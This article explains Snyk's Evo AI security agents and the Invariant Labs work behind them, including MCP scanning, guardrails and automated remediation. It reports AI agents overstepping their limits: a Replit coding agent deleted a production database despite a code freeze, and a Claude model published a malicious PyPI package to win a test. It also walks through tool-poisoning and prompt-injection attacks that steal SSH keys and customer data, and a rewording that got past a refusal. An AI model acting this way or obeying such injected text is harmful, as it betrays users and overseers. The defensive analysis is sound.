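# Evo by Snyk: a system of AI agents for securing AI software

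## What Snyk announced in October 2025 and what it built on

Evo is a line of Snyk security products for software that contains AI. Snyk announced it on 22 October 2025 as an "agentic security orchestration system": a group of AI agents, each with one security job, and a coordinating agent that assigns them work in response to requests typed in plain English. The agents find the AI models and tools in a company's software, test them for weaknesses, set rules for their use and fix faults. Snyk has since regrouped this work into products, and its *Overview* of Evo for customers lists three of them: AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM), which keeps an inventory of AI components and applies policy to them; Agentic Development Security (ADS), which governs AI coding agents; and Continuous Offensive Security (COS), which attacks a customer's systems to find weaknesses.

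AI-native applications, whose main functions depend on AI models or agents, pose security problems that conventional programs don't. A conventional program does the same thing each time it gets the same input, so a scanner can find the faulty line in its code. A language model can answer the same question in different ways, and an attacker can change its behaviour with a well-chosen sentence, without changing any code. Many companies also don't know which AI tools their staff have adopted, a problem the industry calls shadow AI. Snyk's launch release (2025) cited two Gartner reports from June 2025, in which one in three security leaders had already experienced prompt injection (an attack explained below) and 52% of organisations confirmed that employees were building their own generative AI applications without a proper check of the risks. Snyk gave no sample size for either figure.

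Snyk came to Evo from application security. Quinn calls the company London-born in *Snyk To Strengthen AI Defence Offering with Invariant Labs Deal*. It sells scanners that developers run as they work. Snyk's brochure *Secure Every Layer, Empower Every Team*, which predates the Evo launch, lists scanners for a customer's own code, open-source packages, containers, cloud configuration and running web applications. Snyk said it had over 4,500 customers when Evo launched.

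### Agents, tools and poisoned descriptions

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little human direction. A coding agent asked to fix a failing test will open the relevant files, edit them and run the test, repeating these steps until the test passes. Many of the tools agents use come from outside. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. An MCP server for email might offer a tool for sending a message, with a written description of what the tool does and what information it needs. The model reads that description to work out when and how to use the tool.

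Prompt injection exploits all this reading by placing text where a model will read it, written to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an agent sorts its owner's email, and one message contains a line asking for the last ten invoices to be sent to a stranger's address. A person would find the email suspicious, but the model receives the owner's request and the stranger's line as one run of text and may act on both. In the words of the software developer Simon Willison, language models "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens", tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes.

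Tool poisoning is prompt injection hidden in a tool's description. The name comes from Invariant Labs, a Swiss research company whose *MCP Security Notification* (2025) illustrates the attack with a tool that adds two numbers. The user sees an adding tool, but the description given to the model also includes instructions to read a file of stored credentials and the user's private SSH key (which lets a developer log in to remote machines), put the contents in a spare field called "sidenote", and distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Invariant tried this on Cursor, a popular coding agent, which read the files and sent them off. Cursor asked the user to confirm the tool call, but the confirmation window did not display the stolen key.

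Invariant Labs also described two worse versions. In a "rug pull", whoever runs the server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. In "shadowing", a malicious tool changes how the agent uses someone else's tool. When Invariant connected Cursor to a trustworthy email tool and a bogus tool for adding numbers, Cursor sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. Invariant ran these demonstrations with one agent on servers it had prepared, so they show that the attack works, but not how often anyone tries it.

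### Invariant Labs and the June 2025 purchase

Invariant Labs grew out of its founders' research at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, and became an official ETH spin-off in August 2024 (Fischer, 2024, *ETH Spin-Off*). Marc Fischer, its chief executive, led the company with Luca Beurer-Kellner and the professors Martin Vechev and Florian Tramèr.

Much of Invariant Labs' early work was on constraining agents and measuring whether the constraints hold. In July 2024 it proposed a system of hard constraints on agents with formal guarantees, and in August it invited the public to trick an agent into revealing a secret password. AgentDojo, its best-known project, is a benchmark that scores both an agent's usefulness and its security. Both matter because an agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure but useless. When it bought the company, Snyk (2025) noted that AgentDojo had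 won first prize in the SafeBench competition and that Invariant had recently discovered a flaw in the widely used MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site.

Snyk announced its purchase of Invariant Labs on 24 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported that the price was undisclosed. Snyk gained four tools along with the researchers. Guardrails lets developers write rules for an agent's behaviour and checks them automatically. Explorer displays the record of an agent's steps. Gateway sits between an agent and its model provider, records the traffic and can block a call. MCP-scan checks the MCP servers on a machine for poisoned descriptions.

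In the acquisition release, Snyk (2025) presented the deal as a major advance for Snyk Labs, its new research arm. Labs builds early versions of AI security tools for people to try, and the tools that mature go into Evo. In a Labs post on launch day, Snyk (2025) called Labs "the innovation engine behind Evo". According to the earlier brochure, Labs was investigating AI bills of materials (inventories of the models, datasets, agents, MCP servers and related parts in a piece of software), model risk registries, threat modelling, and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), while Invariant was studying agent security "in parallel". All four Labs topics appeared as Evo agents in October.

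By August, Snyk (2025) was describing the Invariant team as "fully integrated into Snyk's research arm" and had released a preview of toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a dangerous combination of tools that may each be harmless alone, in which one lets in text from strangers, another reads private data, and a third can send data out.

### The launch

Snyk presented Evo at the opening of an AI Security Summit in San Francisco, of which it was a founding sponsor. The centre of the design was the Workflow Agent, which takes one plain-language request and turns it into work for several specialised task agents. Snyk gave no worked example in the release, but a security engineer might ask Evo to find every application that uses an unapproved model and get each one fixed. The Workflow Agent would have one task agent search, another rank the results by risk and another propose repairs. A separate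 Reporting Agent would turn the findings of all the agents into reports. The task agents were these:

| Task agent | Job in the launch design |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Map the AI models, datasets and MCP servers in use |
| MCP Scan | Find the MCP servers on developers' machines, monitor their use and enforce guardrails (automatic rules that allow, block or flag an action) |
| Threat Modeling | Work out from the code how someone could attack an AI application |
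| Red Teaming | Attack models, agents and applications to expose weaknesses |
| AI Risk Registry | Score models and MCP servers on security, compliance and handling of data |
| Policy | Turn rules written in plain language into rules that software enforces |
| Fix | Repair faults directly, or propose a code change for review |

Snyk organised the work around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a scheme for training fighter pilots. A security team observes by listing the AI in its organisation, orients itself with threat models and simulated attacks, decides on policies, and acts through fixes, tickets and guardrails on running software. The team then repeats the loop, because a developer may have added a new model or tool in the meantime. The agents fit the four stages loosely, since MCP Scan both observes and acts, and the Policy Agent both decides and acts. On its Evo product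 page, Snyk grouped much the same agents under different headings (discover, assess, defend, govern), so the loop is probably meant more to explain Evo to buyers than to describe how the software runs.

When Snyk announced Evo, it offered the system as an experimental preview for some customers to try and promised broader availability in early 2026. In its Labs post, Snyk limited the full orchestration system to approved design partners, customers who try an early version and help shape it, and said only that the wider release would come "in 2026". Every Snyk user could immediately run three experimental command-line tools, for AI bills of materials, red teaming and MCP scanning.

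### The case for an orchestrator

Those three tools ran without the Workflow Agent, even though Snyk had based its case on orchestration. Snyk argued in the release that AI risk covers several areas, each of which needs its own specialised control, and that controls made for deterministic software, which behaves the same way every time, will not work on AI. It said a company that buys the new controls one by one from different vendors will coordinate them too slowly, so it needs one system that directs many agents. In an interview for CRN's *5 Things To Know On Snyk’s New Agentic Security System*, Manoj Nair, Snyk's chief innovation officer, said, "Our power here is not that we built a bunch of agents." He said the power lay in the orchestrator, which was open enough to direct other vendors' agents too.

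*Agentic Development Security* (Tanzer and Arpino, 2026), a conference talk by two Snyk employees, recounted incidents with little in common, which suggest that AI software needs several kinds of control. A coding agent at the software company Replit ignored an instruction to freeze the code and deleted a production database. Attackers used a malicious code editor extension to copy almost 4,000 of GitHub's internal repositories. A scanner that looks for flaws in newly written code would not have stopped either one.

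A control need not be an agent, though. MCP-scan was a useful command-line program before Evo existed. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI meets DevSecOps* (2025), Nair said he preferred many narrow agents to one broad one because each should have "just enough agency" for its speciality. (SiliconANGLE's video arm was a paid media partner of the summit.) That is sensible, since a narrow agent can do less damage if someone hijacks it, but it doesn't settle whether listing or scoring models requires an agent at all.

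The claim about deterministic controls is weaker, and most of the evidence against it comes from Snyk. Tanzer and Arpino explained that Snyk first relied on rule files, written instructions that tell a coding agent to scan its own code, but that agents did not always follow them. Snyk now recommends hooks, small programs that start a scan whenever the agent writes a file, so scanning no longer depends on the model following instructions. Arpino also described testing a prototype on his own machine. The AI model Claude refused when he asked it to read a file of secrets. When he then asked for the secret key in different words, Claude tried to open the file, and a fixed rule blocked it.

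Evo also came to use deterministic rules. Two months after the launch, *From Code to Agents* (Huszcza, 2025) introduced Evo Agent Guard, whose engine combines "deterministic rules with custom ML detectors". Snyk later advertised deterministic engines on a product page as the independent check on its agents' work. Invariant had already proposed a similar approach in 2024, with hard constraints on agents, before Snyk bought the company.

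A narrower version of the claim is true. No list of forbidden phrases or code patterns will catch every prompt injection, because an attacker can always reword it, and a trained detector may catch some that a list misses. But a rule that limits an agent's actions, such as one that forbids it to open a certain file, works however the attack is worded, provided the software enforces the rule on every route to the file.

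Snyk published no measurements to support the claim that separate tools are too slow to coordinate. Nair's launch essay, Snyk's *Why We Built Evo* (2025), cites conversations with over 300 security chiefs, technology chiefs and AI platform teams in twelve months, and in it Nair complains of "point solutions and marketing theater". Those conversations are some evidence, but Nair had a platform to sell, and Snyk's earlier brochure had already blamed "tool sprawl" for gaps in ordinary application security, so the complaint isn't specific to AI. Toxic flows support it better, because the danger lies in the combination. A tool that inspects each MCP server separately could pass every one of them, so someone has to combine the findings. But Snyk did that within a single scanner in August 2025, before it had announced any orchestrator. Having a language model plan the work is one way to combine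 the findings, but Snyk has not shown that it is the fastest.

Nair's ranking of the orchestrator above the agents depends heavily on it coordinating those other vendors' agents, because any integrated suite can coordinate its own parts. Snyk's launch-day release described the Workflow Agent as "orchestrating both Snyk and non-Snyk agents alike", but Nair told CRN the same day that it "today is orchestrating our agents" and could take on others. Judging by what customers later got, Nair's wording looks more accurate. *Navigating the EVO Interface*, a Snyk training page, describes the Workflow Agent as a chat panel on the right of the screen, for people who would rather type a question than click through the inventory. *Platform surfaces*, a page in Snyk's product documentation, lists a chat, an inventory, policies and reports, but nothing for directing other companies' agents. It does list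 an Evo MCP server, but that lets an outside agent connect to Evo and use it.

### How much of Evo comes from Invariant

In the launch release, Snyk credited the MCP Scan Agent to "Snyk's pioneering MCP research" and never named Invariant. The Labs post of the same day similarly credits "MCP Security pioneers" with originating the idea of toxic flows, again without naming Invariant. Snyk owned Invariant by then, so the wording is defensible, but a reader could not tell from it where the work began. *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, Snyk's guide for customers, more plainly credits "Snyk researchers" with showing that a malicious server can override the instructions of trusted ones. That finding matches what Invariant published in April 2025, almost three months before Snyk bought it.

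The scanner's history, however, is well documented. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, lists Snyk's Agent Scan as formerly Invariant's mcp-scan, created on 7 April 2025, six days after the post on tool poisoning. The catalogue still listed the project under Invariant's name on 20 January 2026, three months after Evo's launch. Snyk explains in its instructions for the renamed scanner that it can run in the background and report its results to a customer's Evo account. Snyk also has a separate page for the tool under the name *Evo Agent Scan*.

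In its August 2025 release, Snyk also named the Invariant team as contributors to toxic flow analysis. Tanzer and Arpino dated Snyk's research on agent skills to the period after the acquisition. Agent skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task.

Agent Guard seems likely to have come from Invariant's Guardrails, but this is an inference from weaker evidence. The two products do much the same job, and Plushcap's *From Code to Agents*, an aggregator's entry for the announcement, lists Invariant's co-founder Beurer-Kellner as one of three authors. Snyk's own page names only Huszcza, and Snyk did not state in the announcement that one product came from the other. The agents for discovery, threat modelling, red teaming and risk scoring correspond to topics that Snyk's brochure assigned to Snyk Labs while Invariant worked alongside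 it. Snyk drew no connection between Invariant and the Workflow Agent in either of its launch-day announcements.

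## Finding the AI in use and testing it for weaknesses

A security team can only test the AI it knows about, so Evo starts with an inventory. Suppose an online furniture shop runs an assistant, written in Python, that answers customers' messages. The assistant uses one open-source language model, whose developer trained it on one public dataset of customer-service conversations. Its tools come from two MCP servers. The shop wrote the orders server, which looks up purchases and delivery addresses. A stranger runs the parcel-tracking server and has poisoned the tracking tool's description with an instruction for the model to add the customer's name, address and phone number to every tracking request.

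### Listing the AI in the code

The Discovery Agent builds an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) by reading a company's source code. According to Snyk's documentation page *AI asset visibility*, Evo scans a customer's code repositories within 24 hours of receiving them. It finds models by searching configuration files and manifests, which list the packages a program needs. It finds agents, tools and MCP servers by searching the code for the libraries and patterns that developers commonly use to build them.

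Some entries don't come from the customer's files. If Snyk's own risk database has a record of a model, Snyk adds the datasets behind that model and any earlier models it derives from. The furniture shop's AI-BOM might look like this:

| Component | Type | How Evo would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source language model | Model | A configuration file names it |
| Customer-service conversations | Dataset | Snyk's database links it to the model |
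| Orders server | MCP server | Its code is in the shop's repository |
| Order lookup | Tool | The orders server offers it |
| Connection to the parcel-tracking server | MCP client | The assistant's code opens the connection |

The parcel-tracking server's code is on the stranger's computer, so the inventory records only that the assistant connects to the server. That is useful, but it doesn't reveal the poisoned description. The dataset entry could also mislead. If the shop had trained the model further on its old support tickets, Snyk's database would have no record of them, and the list would still look complete.

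Evo reads only Python and TypeScript code, so it would probably miss an agent written in Java unless a configuration file named the model. A program may also take its model from a setting stored outside the repository, and staff who paste documents into a chatbot's website leave no trace in the code. To find components that a company has built in its own style, Evo picks out code that resembles an AI component, has a language model check it, and shows it to the customer with a confidence level. If the customer accepts it, Evo applies the same pattern in later scans. Snyk also supports CycloneDX, a standard format for software inventories, so a company can keep its AI-BOM with its lists of ordinary packages.

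Snyk's *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) gives the first large set of results, from more than 500 scans of customers' code in the last quarter of 2025. Snyk counted 0.24 models per repository but 0.68 AI components of all kinds, and 28.4% of the organisations had an agent framework or an MCP server. These customers had chosen to try Evo, so they may well use more AI than most companies.

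Snyk's counts don't support some of its claims. The 0.68 includes the models, which leaves fewer than two other components per model, not the "two to three" Snyk wrote. In its March release, Snyk (2026) changed this to "nearly three times as many untracked software components", although a scan of the code can't show whether a company was already tracking them. Snyk also reports "0.46 datasets per model" in its summary, but later in the same document it uses 46% for a different measure, the share of customers with models who have at least one dataset listed.

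The scans found no model for 37% of active customers, but they did find AI tools, agents or frameworks for about half of those. Snyk says these customers were still building and had not yet deployed a traceable model. The scans may equally have missed their models, and only a comparison with a hand-made inventory could distinguish between the two explanations.

### Scanning tools and skills

Agent Scan, the scanner that Invariant Labs released as MCP-scan, can check the parcel-tracking server. It reads the configuration files in which agents such as Cursor and Claude Code list their MCP servers, connects to each server and collects the tool descriptions. It also reads agent skills. It checks this text partly on the user's machine and partly through an online service that Snyk runs. A developer at the furniture shop could run it on the assistant's MCP configuration file.

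Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* separates issues, which need prompt action, from warnings, which are potential threats. Issues include hidden instructions in a tool description, a description that refers to another server's tool, and a skill containing a suspicious download link. Warnings include skills that handle passwords insecurely and descriptions containing words such as "important" or "crucial", which are common in both poisoned and legitimate descriptions.

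For the furniture shop, Agent Scan should flag the instruction to send customers' details. It might also report a toxic flow, because the tracking tool returns text from outside, the orders server reads private addresses, and a tracking request sends data out. That warning would apply even if an honest company ran the parcel server, because combining the order lookup with the tracking tool makes a leak possible.

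Scanning a server once gives no protection against a rug pull, since the change comes later. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) describes a defence called tool pinning. The scanner computes a hash of each tool, a short fingerprint that changes if the description does, and compares it with the hash from the previous scan. If the stranger had waited a month before poisoning the tracking tool, the next scan would produce a warning. But a harmless update would produce the same warning, so someone has to check what changed. Pinning also gives no protection between scans, and it misses changes to the server's program that leave the description the same.

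Many MCP servers run on the user's machine, and Agent Scan has to start them to get their descriptions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, pointed out that any malicious code in a server's start-up routine will run before the scan finishes. The scanner now shows the user each command and asks for permission to run it, and Snyk recommends an isolated environment for servers the user doesn't trust.

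Evo's company-wide version avoids the problem differently, by matching each local server against a catalogue of servers that Snyk has already assessed, without starting it, according to Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*. If the server isn't in the catalogue, Evo labels it "Discovery only" and gives it no risk score. This is safer, but security teams get no assessment of the obscure servers they probably know least about. Evo contacts remote servers directly, so it could read the parcel server's descriptions unless the server required a password.

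All this sends data to Snyk. Agent Scan shares skills, tool names and descriptions, and details of the agent applications on the machine. It does not store the contents or results of tool calls, so it should not store the shop's customer addresses. According to Snyk, an earlier version also attached a persistent anonymous identifier to a user's scans unless the user opted out. Evo stores the text files of each skill, but not the contents of its code files. The text files can contain descriptions of internal systems or a password that a developer has pasted in, so a company should check its skills for such information before it turns the scanner on.

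### How the scanner did in outside tests

Zhao's group, from the National University of Singapore and Peking University, generated 120 malicious MCP servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. MCP-scan detected four of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Ten servers were built around that attack, so the scanner apparently missed most of the cases it was designed to detect.

The other servers mostly hid the attack where MCP-scan doesn't look, such as in the server's code or in the results its tools return. This is a serious limit of the design. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that an attack through a tool's results succeeded in every trial, with every combination of agent program and model they tried. If the stranger moved the attack from the tracking tool's description to its delivery updates, Agent Scan would probably miss it. The researchers included no harmless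 servers, so their test gives no false-alarm rate. Snyk has changed the scanner since the test.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured both missed malicious skills and false alarms in *MalSkillBench*, using 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and ran each one they generated in an isolated environment to confirm that it worked as intended. Agent Scan caught 28.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 82 of the harmless ones, or about 2%. A scanner from Sentry, assisted by a language model, had the highest detection rate at 98.4%, but it wrongly flagged 937 harmless skills.

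Agent Scan did much better on the 703 malicious skills in the collection that came from ClawHub, a public marketplace, catching 77.2% of them. But two accounts had published 81% of those skills, so a scanner could catch most of them by recognising a few large campaigns. The lower figure is a better guide to how Agent Scan would handle a wider range of attacks. Guo and colleagues classed Agent Scan as a tool that applies fixed rules, but Snyk describes an additional check through its online service, so their result may not reflect everything the product does.

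Snyk's own figures, quoted in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), are far better. Snyk reports detection of 90% to 100%, with no false alarms on 100 harmless skills. The two tests' false-alarm results are compatible, because a scanner that wrongly flags 2% of harmless skills would still make no mistakes on 100 of them about one time in eight. The detection results differ too much to be explained by chance, and the most likely reason is that the two tests used different malicious skills.

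More outside tests of Agent Scan would help, but Snyk makes them difficult. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) left the tool out of a comparison of skill scanners because it relies on Snyk's private service and signature database, so other researchers couldn't reproduce the results. According to the scanner's instructions, Snyk also treats large-scale scanning through the standard service as abuse and will block the accounts of users who do it. Anyone who wants to scan thousands of skills has to ask Snyk for separate access.

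### Why a finding is not a proven attack

Most findings describe something an attacker could use, and many legitimate tools fit that description. *Security Audit* (2026), from the public agent-skill directory Skills.sh, shows Snyk's assessment of a skill that searches source code for security flaws. Snyk rated the skill high-risk for the way it handles credentials and added a medium warning because it reads public sources, including vulnerability databases. Both findings may be right, but neither suggests that the skill's author meant harm.

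Even a deliberately poisoned description may not fool an agent. In one of Zhao's tests, a poisoned description fooled a simple agent program every time. When the researchers gave that program the standing instructions that Cursor gives its models, the attack's success rate fell to 6.7%. A scanner that reads only the description can't predict whether an attack will succeed, because that also depends on the agent.

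Scanners also differ in what they flag. *Context Matters* (2026), a study of skill marketplaces, reports that among skills listed on Skills.sh, Socket's scanner classed 3.8% of those it checked as malicious, Snyk's 7.7% and Agent Trust Hub's 13.8%.

The difference between findings and attacks matters for Snyk's own statistics. Snyk reports on its Agent Scan page that 13.4% of agent skills have at least one critical issue, and it gives a figure of 1,467 malicious payloads in a headline there. Yet Guo's group cites Snyk as having confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or 1.9%. The headline number would be 37% of that sample, so it probably counts skills with any kind of finding. If 1.9% is the true rate, the error rates from *MalSkillBench* imply that a security team would have to investigate about 80 false alarms for every 22 to 59 malicious skills caught.

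Snyk's largest body of data comes from developers' machines. Its June release (Snyk, 2026) described anonymised records from nearly 9,700 developer environments. More than half had MCP servers installed, the busiest had more than 80 running at once, and 43% of developers used two or more AI coding environments simultaneously. One in 12 developers with MCP servers had a high or critical finding. That figure excludes developers without MCP servers, so the share of all developers was lower, perhaps 4% or 5%. Snyk did not report how many of the findings were attacks.

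The figures on skills come from a separate analysis of early design partners for Evo ADS, Snyk's product for governing coding agents, and Snyk gave no sample size. Nearly one in four developers had at least one skill, with an average of 18 each, and more than one in ten skills referred to external dependencies or to instructions hosted elsewhere. These references are a weakness because whoever controls the external content can change what the agent loads, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done so.

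### Scoring risks and modelling threats

A team with so many findings needs a way to decide which to check first. For ordinary software, it can look up known flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue, but Snyk points out that no such entries exist for AI models. Evo's Risk Intelligence Agent is meant to fill this gap by adding information to each entry in the AI-BOM, including security signals and measures of bias and hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact).

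According to its documentation, Snyk scores each MCP server from 0 to 1,000 on five risks: manipulative wording, hidden instructions, exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the power to do damage. By default, a score of 600 or more on any of them raises an issue. An overall score also reflects the server's popularity, who maintains it and whether it is an official product. For local servers with available source code, it includes code quality and the risks in dependencies. Snyk doesn't explain how it weights these factors.

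In the furniture shop, the parcel-tracking server should get a high risk score for its hidden instructions and unknown maintainer. The shop's own orders server might also score high because it reads private data, even though that is its job. The scores also depend on the scan's accuracy. If the detector missed the hidden instructions, the parcel server would get a misleadingly low score on that risk.

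Threat modelling examines a system's whole design instead of scoring its parts. A threat model describes what an attacker might want from the system, how they could reach it, and where data crosses from an untrusted part to a trusted one. People usually work this out from diagrams, which go out of date as the code changes. Snyk says Evo's Secure Design Agent, called the Threat Modeling Agent in the launch design, is meant to build "live AI threat models" from a system's code and architecture.

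A good threat model of the support assistant would show that customers' addresses can reach an outside company through tracking requests. The shop could then stop passing addresses to that part of the system. This would protect customers even if no scanner detected the poison. But code alone doesn't show what the shop has promised its customers about privacy, so a person would have to add that. Snyk has described this agent in much less detail than its scanners, and no outside researchers appear to have tested it.

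### Attacking the running system

Evo COS, Snyk's product for continuous offensive security, attacks the running application to find out what can go wrong, whereas inventories, scans and threat models only predict it. It automates penetration testing, in which a company authorises someone to attack its systems and report the flaws. In its August release, Snyk (2026) said a typical manual test takes 15 days and costs between $20,000 and $100,000, after which developers keep changing the software for the rest of the year. COS repeats its tests as the application changes.

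It uses fixed rules to check for well-understood flaws, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. Language models look for flaws that depend on what the application is for. In the furniture shop, for example, one customer might be able to open another's order by changing a number in a web address. A tester has to know that orders are private to recognise this as a flaw. COS uses the results of Snyk's other scans to decide where to concentrate.

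Snyk (2026) said in its May release that a separate model must confirm that an attacker could exploit a flaw before COS reports it. A COS finding should therefore be stronger evidence than a warning from Agent Scan. But it still depends on a language model's judgement, and a strict model could reject real flaws along with false ones.

Agent Red Teaming, which is part of COS, does the same job for AI agents and other applications that use language models. It tests whether an attacker could inject instructions, misuse the agent's tools or extract private data, including over several turns of conversation. It might show that a customer can get the furniture shop's assistant to disclose someone else's address. It might also detect the leak to the parcel-tracking server, but only if the team tests with the real server connected. Many teams use harmless stand-ins for outside services during tests.

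A clean result is also hard to interpret, because a model can respond differently each time. If an attack works once in 50 attempts on average, 20 attempts will all fail about two-thirds of the time. Repeated testing is more likely to find such an attack, which is a good reason to run COS continuously.

Snyk has not published detection or false-alarm rates for COS. In the August release, it said that rival products already score 100% on leading benchmarks and that it was building harder ones modelled on its design partners' systems. In the meantime, a prospective customer could plant known flaws in a copy of its own application and count how many COS finds.

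## Setting rules for AI agents, enforcing them and fixing flaws

Once the furniture shop knows which models and tools its support assistant uses, it can decide what they may do. Evo's Policy Agent turns a sentence in plain English into a rule that software can enforce. When Evo launched, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that these rules would govern AI in development and in running applications. In its March 2026 release, Snyk described a narrower use, in which the rules run during continuous integration, the automated process that builds and tests a program whenever a developer changes its code.

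### From a sentence to a build check

Suppose the shop's security team types "block unverified models from accessing production data". A colleague would roughly understand this, but software needs a definition for each term.

| Term | A definition the shop might choose |
|---|---|
| Block | Fail the build, so that the new version can't go live |
| Unverified | Missing from a list of models, each at an exact version, that the security team has tested |
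| Models | Every model in the application's AI-BOM, including those it reaches over the internet |
| Accessing | Receiving data through any tool or MCP server connected to the application |
| Production data | Records of real customers, including copies in test databases |

With these definitions, the build fails if both of the following conditions are true:

1. The application uses at least one model whose name and version are not on the approved list.
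2. The application connects to at least one tool or MCP server that the shop has labelled as a source of real customers' records.

The support assistant always meets the second condition because the orders server returns purchases and addresses. The build therefore passes as long as the security team has tested the model. If a developer later switches to a newer version, the build fails until someone tests that version too.

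"Accessing" is the easiest word to misinterpret. If the Policy Agent took it to mean connecting directly to a database, the check would find no such connection in the assistant's code, because the orders server connects to the database instead. The check would then let an untested model through in every build. "Unverified" could also be misinterpreted. Some websites that host models mark certain publishers as verified, and a rule based on that mark would accept a model from one of those publishers even if nobody at the shop had tested it.

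A mistake in the translation repeats at every build. The team can find such mistakes by reading the conditions and trying them on a few builds where it already knows the right answer, including one that connects an untested model to the orders server. The rule also can't block a model that is missing from the AI-BOM.

Even a correct version of this rule wouldn't stop the poisoned parcel-tracking tool, because the tool can leak addresses through an approved model. To stop the leak, the shop needs a rule about where customers' details may go, which software can best enforce when the assistant tries to send them.

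### Stopping an agent while it works

Guardrails, which Snyk acquired with Invariant Labs, can enforce that kind of rule. It checks the sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results against rules that a developer has written. A rule can match a single call, such as a command to delete a database, or one call that follows another.

The furniture shop could forbid any tracking request that follows an order lookup and contains a phone number. The assistant would look up the order as usual, then obey the poisoned description and prepare a tracking request containing the customer's number. Guardrails would block the request before it was sent. But a rule that recognises phone numbers by their digits would miss a number that the model had spelled out in words.

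Agent Guard does a similar job for coding agents. In March, Snyk said it stops destructive commands in real time. In June, Snyk announced Evo ADS, which has three layers of control. The first inspects the MCP servers, skills and other tools that a coding agent uses. The second blocks destructive actions before they run and limits which systems the agent can reach. The third scans the code the agent writes and fixes flaws in it. These layers closely match three products in the March release (Agent Scan, Agent Guard and Snyk Studio, which builds security checks into coding agents), so Evo ADS is probably a bundle of them.

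Snyk doesn't mention Guardrails or Invariant in either release, so Agent Guard's descent from Guardrails remains an inference.

Agent Guard and Evo ADS monitor agents that write software, so they wouldn't protect the shop's assistant while it talks to customers. For running applications, Snyk's March release offered tests but no product that blocks an agent's actions, so the shop would need Guardrails or something like it.

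Snyk also argues that such controls must sit outside the model. Its *A First Look at Evo Agentic AppSec* (2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. During an internal security test, a Claude model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages, to win a hacking exercise. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The test's instructions described the environment as sealed, but it wasn't. According to Snyk, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that would have prevented this. The incident is good evidence that an instruction can't replace a technical barrier, though the barrier doesn't have to come from Snyk.

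Snyk was also trying out Malicious Code Defense, which controls package installation. It blocks packages identified as malware in a published warning, and customers can also set it to hold back new releases for a fixed period. This waiting period works before anyone has written a warning, so it could have helped on 4 August 2026, when attackers put malware into releases of keyv, a JavaScript package. But it would also delay an urgent security fix unless someone made an exception.

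### Checking the build or checking the action

A build check examines an application before any customer uses it, but it misses later changes, such as a rug pull by the owner of the parcel-tracking server. It also can't stop a coding agent from deleting a database while a developer is still working. A check on the agent's actions can catch both because it examines the actual call and its contents, but it works only on the routes it covers. If a rule bars an agent from using its file-deletion tool, the agent might write a short script that deletes the files instead.

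False blocks do more harm while an agent is working than during a build. If a build check wrongly rejects a new version, a developer loses some time and asks for an exception, but customers notice nothing. Suppose a check on the support assistant wrongly blocks one tool call in 1,000, and the assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day with five calls in each. The check would interrupt about ten conversations daily. The security team might then loosen the rule and let real attacks through.

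A check on actions also adds a delay to every call, while a build check adds one only once per change. Matching a fixed pattern is almost instant, but if a detector based on a machine-learning model took 0.3 seconds per call, five calls would add 1.5 seconds to a customer's wait. Snyk gives no false-block rates or delays in its March and June releases, so a buyer would have to measure them in a trial.

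The shop has reason to use both checks, because the build check suits facts visible in the code, such as which model the assistant uses, and the check on actions suits the contents of each call.

### From the Fix Agent to the Remediation Agent

Blocking an action doesn't fix the underlying flaw. The Fix Agent in the launch design could repair AI security problems without waiting for a review. Its apparent successor, the Remediation Agent, mainly repairs ordinary flaws in open-source packages and in a customer's own code. It always submits its fixes as pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a person reviews before merging.

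Snyk first tried giving a language model a list of flaws to fix. According to Snyk's *Remediation Agents, Demystified* (2026), the model was only occasionally right, and reviewing its changes took developers about as long as fixing the flaws by hand. The usual advice for a vulnerable package is to upgrade it, but a newer version may work differently and break the program.

In a May post, Snyk (2026) explained how the agent handles this. Suppose the furniture shop's orders server uses a package with a known flaw. The agent goes through these steps:

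1. Snyk scans the project and finds the flaw.
2. It tells the model which version removes the flaw, how likely the upgrade is to break the program, and whether the program ever runs the vulnerable code.
3. The model changes the code.
4. Snyk scans the project again, and the model revises its work if the flaw is still there.

By August the agent also ran any unit tests in the project, which check small parts of a program separately. In a live demonstration, Ryan McMorrow, who leads Snyk's remediation products, asked the agent why it rated an upgrade of the Glob package as high-risk. The agent listed what had changed in the new version, including how the package returns its results. It can use this information to adapt the code that depends on the package.

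At first, a developer had to start each run. In October Snyk introduced campaigns, in which a security team chooses which flaws to fix, in which code repositories and on what schedule. The agent then runs on Snyk's computers and opens pull requests for developers to review.

That review could become the new bottleneck. In the May post, Snyk said it was detecting six vulnerabilities for every one that customers fixed. At that rate, customers would have to merge six times as many fixes to keep the backlog from growing, and a person would have to approve each one.

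### How good the fixes are

Snyk's main evidence for the Remediation Agent comes from VulnBump, its own benchmark for upgrading vulnerable packages. Snyk reported the results in its October 2026 post *Turn Your Vulnerability Backlog Into Pull Requests With Agentic Remediation*. Three set-ups attempted the same 307 upgrades with the same AI model. According to *Snyk Sends Its Remediation Agent After the Backlog in Campaigns* (2026), a fix counted as mergeable only if it met four conditions:

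- The project's packages still worked together.
- A new scan no longer found the flaw.
- The application built successfully.
- Every test that had passed before the upgrade still passed.

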